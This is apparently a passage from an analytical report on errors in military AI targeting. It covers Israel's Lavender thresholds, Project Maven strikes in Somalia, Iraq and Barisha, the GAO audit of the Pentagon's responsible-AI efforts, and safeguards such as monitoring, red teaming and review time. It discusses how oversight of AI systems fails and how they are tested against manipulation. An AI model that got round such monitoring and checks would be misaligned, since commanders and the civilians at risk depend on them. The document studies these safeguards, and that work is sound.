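The military has spoken more openly about Gospel. In 2023 it said the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is good evidence only if the person works without seeing the recommendation first. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. The 10 percent figure applies to Lavender and does not measure how often Gospel was wrong.

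### The thresholds commanders chose

Abraham's sources said that the number of people Lavender marked depended on the army's threshold for classifying someone as a militant. A hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters, illustrates the effect.

| Lowest score that marks a person | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of all marked who are civilians | Share of those added by the lower bar who are civilians |
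|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | – |
| 70 | 1,600 | 180 | 10% | 21% |
| 50 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 50% | 85% |

All three rows use the same model. A commander who lowers the threshold from 90 to 70 may hear that the list is still 90 percent accurate, even though about one in five of the people she just added is a civilian. An error rate measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at another.

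Commanders also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two of Abraham's sources said officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. A later New York Times investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), found an order from October 7, 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had rarely reached 10. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces followed the law.

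These limits could easily matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, 10 of them because of a wrong label, and each strike kills the marked man and five bystanders. The civilian dead would be 500 bystanders and the 10 mislabeled men. A perfect model would have prevented the 10 wrong strikes and 60 of these deaths. Limiting bystander deaths to one per strike would have prevented 400, even with the same flawed model.

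The miscalculations in Gaza would be the strikes on people wrongly marked as militants, and those where officers expected far fewer bystanders than were there. Deaths that a commander expected and accepted are not miscalculations, because they don't rest on a false belief. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the faults lay in the training labels, the thresholds and the hurried review, as well as in the model. Outsiders cannot estimate how much each contributed, because the scores, target lists and approval records are secret.

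### Somalia before and after Maven

The public evidence on Somalia consists mostly of strike counts and reports of deaths. Shabibi compared civilian harm from US operations there before and after December 2017, when special forces at Baledogle Airbase began to use Project Maven's models. That date comes from Katrina Manson's interviews for her book, not from a Pentagon announcement. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

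The casualty data come from Airwars, whose researchers combine statements from US Africa Command with news reports, photographs, social media posts and military documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law (The Intercept, 2020). An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared US actions since 2007 and 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm, with 91 to 167 civilian deaths. The military has confirmed only six deaths, according to an Al Jazeera article that cites The Guardian. Six deaths are too few to usefully compare the periods before and after Maven.

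The analysis found that harm rose after Maven was introduced. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version, puts that sequence in its headline, where readers can easily take it for cause and effect. But the number of strikes also changed enormously.

| President | US strikes in Somalia | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 48 | 6 |
| Trump, first term | 219 | 55 |
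| Biden | 51 | 13 |
| Trump, second term, to about July 2026 | At least 207 | About 140 |

The first three counts come from The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* and the last from Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), which lists 48 strikes under Biden instead of 51. Strikes were about nine times as frequent in Trump's first term as under Obama. If each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, yearly civilian deaths would also have risen about ninefold, with or without AI.

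Deaths per strike would be a fairer measure, but the rules for strikes also changed. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 111 Airstrikes in Somalia* notes that Trump loosened the restrictions at the start of his first term. Maven arrived within about a year of that change. Looser rules can make each strike more dangerous by allowing attacks on less certain targets or nearer to homes. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars data to study 884 air operations in four countries, and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

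A change in who gathered the data could also affect the comparison. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the information on strikes before 2019, and Airwars took over later. If the later researchers found a larger share of the deaths, harm would appear to rise even if it had stayed the same.

It is also unclear how many of the later strikes involved Maven. If it played a part in one strike in ten and doubled the civilian deaths in those strikes, overall deaths per strike would rise by only 10 percent. The top of Airwars' estimate is 84 percent above the bottom, so a serious problem in the strikes that used AI could not show up in the totals.

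A comparison with another country might separate the two causes if the rules loosened there at the same time but Maven had not arrived. Iraq and Syria are unsuitable because Maven also arrived there in December 2017. Biden's term could provide another test, because strikes in Somalia became much rarer while Maven remained in use across the US military. If deaths per strike fell along with the number of strikes, rules and the choice of targets would seem the more likely cause. With only about 50 strikes, though, one badly mistaken attack could reverse the result.

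The analysis cannot establish whether the rise came from the data, the model, the threshold or the way the system was used. Its more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, is better supported. Gaps in the data make it hard to either blame or credit the software. Newer data may be worse, because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty information in 2025 and, according to Long War Journal, sometimes no longer gives the location of a strike.

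### A correct detection at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

The man known as Barakat, a farm labourer, later told NPR that two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but has never released the results. In 2026, seven years after the strike, Manson's book first disclosed Maven's role.

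If Barakat's account is true, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was the human judgement that its occupants were a threat. Without Maven, the commander might not have noticed the vehicle at all, so an accurate output could have contributed to two deaths. More accurate detection would not have prevented them, and an audit that counted only false labels would record this case as a success.

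### Linking a death to an AI output

For most strikes, outsiders do not know whether the military used AI. An exception is a set of US strikes in Iraq in early 2024, for which Schuyler Moore of Central Command said Maven had helped identify targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. One of the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. In late 2024 the military judged it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, but a Pentagon report in July 2025 confirmed one death, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. An Air Force general sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

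The military has acknowledged both the use of AI and the death of a civilian, but this does not show that Maven was wrong. Maven may have labelled a house as a weapons store, or it may have correctly found a weapons store that al-Rawi happened to be near. Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* reports that Maven's accuracy drops sharply in some conditions, including desert terrain like western Iraq's. That makes an error more plausible, but it does not show what the software displayed before this strike.

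As with decoys, an investigator would need the system's output from that moment and some idea of what the staff would have done without it. The second is harder to establish. Planners may have known of a site for years before Maven marked it, so a false label might have changed nothing.

Strike records also leave out attacks that did not happen. If Maven shows a family near a target and the commander calls off the strike, no casualty monitor will count the lives saved, and if the software misses a real launcher that later kills someone, the death will be attributed to the enemy. To learn whether Maven has made such decisions better or worse overall, the Pentagon would have to examine its logs of cancelled strikes and missed targets as well as its reports of civilian deaths.

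## Audits and tests of safeguards

Possible remedies for errors like the outdated entry for the Minab school and the false report about the Chinese ship include dating target records, marking claims that came from a chatbot and giving reviewers more time. Official guidance already recommends similar measures. An audit can show whether staff follow them, but testing whether they reduce errors requires comparing decisions made with and without them in cases where the right answer is known. Armed forces have published very few such comparisons.

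### Ten Pentagon projects

The fullest public audit is the GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, published on October 14, 2026. It covers the Pentagon's efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the department calls "Responsible AI". A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for this work, and in 2022 the department divided it into 64 lines of effort. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete, Military Times reports. Completing a line of effort does not necessarily make any system more reliable; for example, one of the first that the department finished was appointing officials to lead the others.

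The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The answers below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

| Subject | Answers |
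|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had written them into guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to write them into guidance |
| Requirements for the project | 4 had none that matched the six tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

Some projects were at an early stage, so the systems of the three officials who did not know about monitoring may still be monitored. But monitoring is hard to add late, because someone has to save the outputs and find out afterwards which were right. The six who had identified risks may simply have looked harder than the other four, and were not necessarily building worse systems.

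The GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent across the department. The officials answered between June and August 2025, before the Pentagon's new AI strategy and the war with Iran.

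The evidence on staffing is firmer because it does not depend on a sample. The division that promotes Responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Its working council, where parts of the department share methods and problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said the council could have helped with difficulties they had during the gap. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs, but it had done neither by October 22, according to KJZZ.

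Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two further answers. The Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where staff handle much of the intelligence behind a target. The Air Force respondent said companies do not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the six tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon can therefore fall short of them without breaking a rule. The survey also cannot show whether projects with an oversight body make fewer errors than those without one. Britain's Ministry of Defence describes its own governance, risk management and training in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which is not an outside audit.

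### Testing before and during use

Testing compares a system's outputs with answers the testers already know. It can reveal coding faults and distribution shift if the test cases resemble what the system will encounter in use. Testing exposed a serious failure in the Air Force program, which was right only about 25 percent of the time from a new angle.

A good test result applies only to a narrow range of conditions. If a model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen pictures, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, but only for pictures of that kind. A force that wanted the same assurance for every combination of four terrains, three types of weather and two sensors would need 24 such tests, or 7,200 pictures without an error. It may not have that many pictures of rare equipment such as enemy missiles.

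A buyer can test a commercial model without seeing how it works, but if the company does not disclose the training pictures, the buyer may unknowingly reuse some of them in the test, which would make the score too high. The Pentagon may also repeat its mistakes from one purchase to the next. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from buying AI, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists the Pentagon among the agencies whose internal policies prevent this.

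Monitoring continues the comparison after deployment, when the enemy and the season may have changed. For example, staff could pick 200 outputs at random each week and investigate which were right. If accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent, errors would rise from about 20 to about 60, and staff would see the problem at once. A fall from 90 to 88 percent would add only about 4 errors, and the count often varies that much by chance. To find launchers the software missed, staff would also have to examine images in which it detected nothing.

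The 18th Airborne Corps' 90-day reviews of Maven come close to this, but public accounts lack accuracy figures from before and after the reviews. The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on how badly models have performed in new conditions, not on a measured drop in errors among units that monitor.

### Dates on data

Provenance helps with old and falsified records. If an entry lists who made it, when and from what evidence, a planner can treat a claim from 2013 differently from one made last month. If the entry also has an expiry date, the software can stop offering the site as a target after that date until someone has rechecked the entry.

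In a hypothetical database of 20,000 sites, 2 percent change their use each year. If nobody checks the entries for seven years, about 13 percent will be wrong. If every entry expires after two years and analysts catch every change when they recheck it, about 2 percent will be wrong at any time. At one hour per check, this would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts. That is a small number for a large military, though some sites would take much longer than an hour.

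In the Minab case, staff reportedly reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, which suggests that regular reviews can't be relied on to catch changes. An analyst who only confirms an entry's old text resets its review date, making a false entry look current. A better rule would require new evidence, such as a recent picture or a separate report, before anyone could renew an entry.

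In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cyber-defence agency CISA published guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers the risks from unreliable data suppliers, deliberately corrupted data, and distribution shift, where the data a system receives gradually diverges from its training data. It recommends tracking where data came from, restricting access to it, and using digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file changes the code.

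Hashes and signatures would not have helped at Minab, where the record stayed the same after the building changed. The guidance is also voluntary, and its publication is not evidence that any military database has become more accurate.

### A source that could disagree

Checking against an independent second source can catch almost any kind of error. It has the best historical record of the safeguards considered here, because officers used direct sensor data to dismiss NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980. However, these are individual cases and not trials.

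A House bill introduced in July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a sensible aim, but a non-AI source may not be independent. The database that listed the Minab school as a military site was a non-AI source, because people had typed in its entries. Unless the bill also required a source with a separate origin, planners could comply by consulting the same record that had misled them. An AI tool that compares new satellite pictures with old ones might have found the error, but using it might not count as verification.

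Any rule that requires a separate source before a strike will also prevent some correct strikes. If staff can find a separate source for only 7 of 10 real launchers, the other 3 can still fire. A commander might reasonably insist on the rule for a building that has stood for decades and relax it for a launcher that is about to fire.

### Attacking one's own systems

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, a friendly team tries to make a system fail in the ways an opponent would. It checks for vulnerability to deliberate manipulation, which ordinary accuracy tests often miss.

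In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which developed defences and public tools for testing them. In 2025 it announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which is meant to build a model red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic exercises. This would fill an important gap, because most published attacks have been carried out on public AI models in laboratories. SABER is evidence that the Pentagon takes the threat seriously, but not that its systems resist attack. The most useful results would probably be secret, since an opponent could learn from them which attacks work.

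Even a successful red team can miss weaknesses. One way to estimate how many remain undiscovered is to have two teams work separately. If the first finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then the second team found half of those the first team found. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The two teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. But teams with the same training and tools tend to find the same weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low.

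Finding a weakness helps only if someone can repair it without causing new errors. Technical defences against altered objects and poisoned data often reduce ordinary accuracy, so both the red team and the people who measure the system's everyday performance should test it again after each repair.

### Screens and training

A better display could help staff notice doubtful outputs, whatever the cause. Along with a box around a truck, it could show the second most likely label, the age of the database entry and how many separate sources support the claim. It could also show the best evidence against the claim, which would help an officer who had searched only for supporting evidence.

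These additions work only if the information behind them is sound. A confidence score of 90 percent from a badly calibrated model would make the display worse. Experiments on explanations have also had mixed results.

A trial of a new display would need to count both the false targets that staff approve and the real ones they reject. For example, software might recommend 100 targets, of which 80 are real and 20 are false. Staff approve 76 real targets and 12 false ones with the old display, but 60 and 6 with the new one. The new display halves the number of wrong approvals, but it also causes staff to reject 16 more real targets. It may have made them more suspicious of every recommendation without making them better at telling real targets from false ones.

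Training is meant to correct both excessive trust and excessive distrust. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that troops need to understand a system's limits and know when not to hand it a decision. The Pentagon may struggle to provide this training with so few specialists. GAO had earlier examined how well the department defined and identified its AI workforce, and a recommendation to assign someone that task, with a deadline, is still open, according to ExecutiveGov.

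Little direct evidence shows which training works. In one experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than similar members of the public, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. An army could test a course by randomly choosing which units take it first, then giving all units the same set of right and wrong recommendations before the rest take the course.

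### When approval becomes a formality

At a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that use AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). If a system proposes targets faster than staff can check them, an officer may approve each one without evaluating it.

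Auditors can't tell from approval records alone whether officers are properly checking the software's recommendations. They also need to know how often the software is right. An officer who approves 99 of 100 recommendations could be doing an excellent job if 99 of them are right, but if only 90 are right, at least 9 of the approvals are wrong.

Supervisors could measure how well staff review recommendations by adding some they know are false and counting how many the staff reject. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The military would have to run these tests in exercises or reliably block any resulting strike. Knowing that some recommendations were false would also keep reviewers alert.

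Setting a minimum time for each review is a more direct remedy. If 20 reviewers share 1,000 targets and each target takes 30 minutes, each reviewer needs 25 hours. In one eight-hour shift, the group could review only 320 targets. A minimum review time would force the commander to choose openly between finding more reviewers, postponing some strikes and going ahead without a proper review.

Extra time alone may not help. The Belgrade bombing happened after weeks of review. Reviewers also need to be able to get new pictures, call someone who knows the area or examine the evidence against a target. Before the Minab strike, cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team had left fewer people to do this.

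### The case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for developing AI. It also says the department should use models without company usage policies that could limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon's AI office has since focused on carrying out the strategy, including its "pace-setting projects", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

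Defense Secretary Hegseth defended the approach in a speech in January. He said the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles take months or years, and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. The argument has force because delay can also kill people. Troops may die in an attack that better software would have detected, and civilians may die because nobody noticed them near a target. Faster adoption might save people like the shepherd whom Maven found on recorded video in under a second.

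Whether it is worth delaying a tool to test it depends on how likely a hidden fault is. Suppose a tool would save 5 lives a month and the test takes six months, so 30 people the tool would have saved die during the wait. Suppose also that a hidden fault would kill 100 people before anyone noticed, and that the test would certainly find it. Waiting then saves lives on average only if the chance of such a fault is above 30 percent. The chance is probably far lower for a tool that sorts supply requests. It could easily be higher for a target-recognition model moving to a new climate, given how Maven performed in the Philippines and Ukraine.

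Militaries sometimes have options between waiting and full use. A unit can run new software beside its existing procedure and compare the results without acting on the new software's output, or it can begin with tasks in which errors do little harm. Both methods produce evidence about reliability while the military gains experience, although they delay some of the benefit. Some safeguards, such as correcting a target database in peacetime, need not delay a new system.

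The Pentagon's 2022 plan says that Responsible AI speeds adoption by making people more willing to trust the systems. Daniels told Military Times that Responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. This is plausible, since commanders have little use for a system they can't rely on. But neither the plan nor Daniels's remark measures how much time testing saves or adds.

The January strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. Those measurements could help settle the dispute if they included wrong strikes, false alarms and missed targets, and not just the number of targets processed per hour.

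Senators Reed, Warner and Coons think the Pentagon has already put speed ahead of governance. In a letter of September 21, they called for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, to investigate the Minab strike and the Chinese ship report. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand that no published intelligence report should contain errors made by AI. No organisation could meet that standard, with or without AI. A limit on the error rate would be easier to enforce, with auditors checking a random sample of reports. Still, the investigations could be useful, because an inspector general with full access could see what the software displayed and what the staff did next.

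### What American law requires

The main American policy, Defense Directive 3000.09, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. It largely leaves out software that recommends a target to a person, though most cases in the public record involve advice. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

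Congress stated a policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy addresses the last step of a launch, but not a false warning that might persuade a president to order one.

The executive branch can also withdraw its own rules. In their letter, the senators criticise the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security. A later administration could restore it or revoke the January strategy just as easily, while changing a law requires Congress.

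The law of war applies whatever technology a force uses, and it requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. Feasibility depends partly on how much time and information they have. A military that chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day might argue that longer checks were not feasible. Critics could reply that the military caused the shortage of time by choosing that pace. The critics have the better argument when the strikes were planned months or years in advance.

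### Agreements and calls between governments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By the end of 2024, more than 50 governments had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration asks governments to test military AI throughout its life, define what each system is for, and train its users, including about automation bias. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

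The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in December 2024 affirming that international law applies to military AI. In late 2025 it passed another on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against the second. Such resolutions do not legally bind governments, and opposition from the two largest nuclear powers makes this one even less likely to change how they build warning systems.

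Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because a person would have ordered the boarding. An agreement to reduce miscalculation would have to cover the advice leaders receive as well as their decisions. For example, two governments could promise to ask each other about suspicious cargo before boarding a ship.

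Crisis communication can stop a wrong output from leading to a wider conflict, though it cannot correct the output itself. Governments can use it to warn each other about an exercise, report a malfunction or explain a strike. These messages are hard to trust because, as Fearon's theory implies, a hostile government would offer the same innocent explanation.

A direct link is therefore most useful when the other side can check the message. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. American carrier aircraft took off to help, and Soviet leaders could have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking this. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done without the message. A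 claim that faulty software had caused a strike would be much harder to check.
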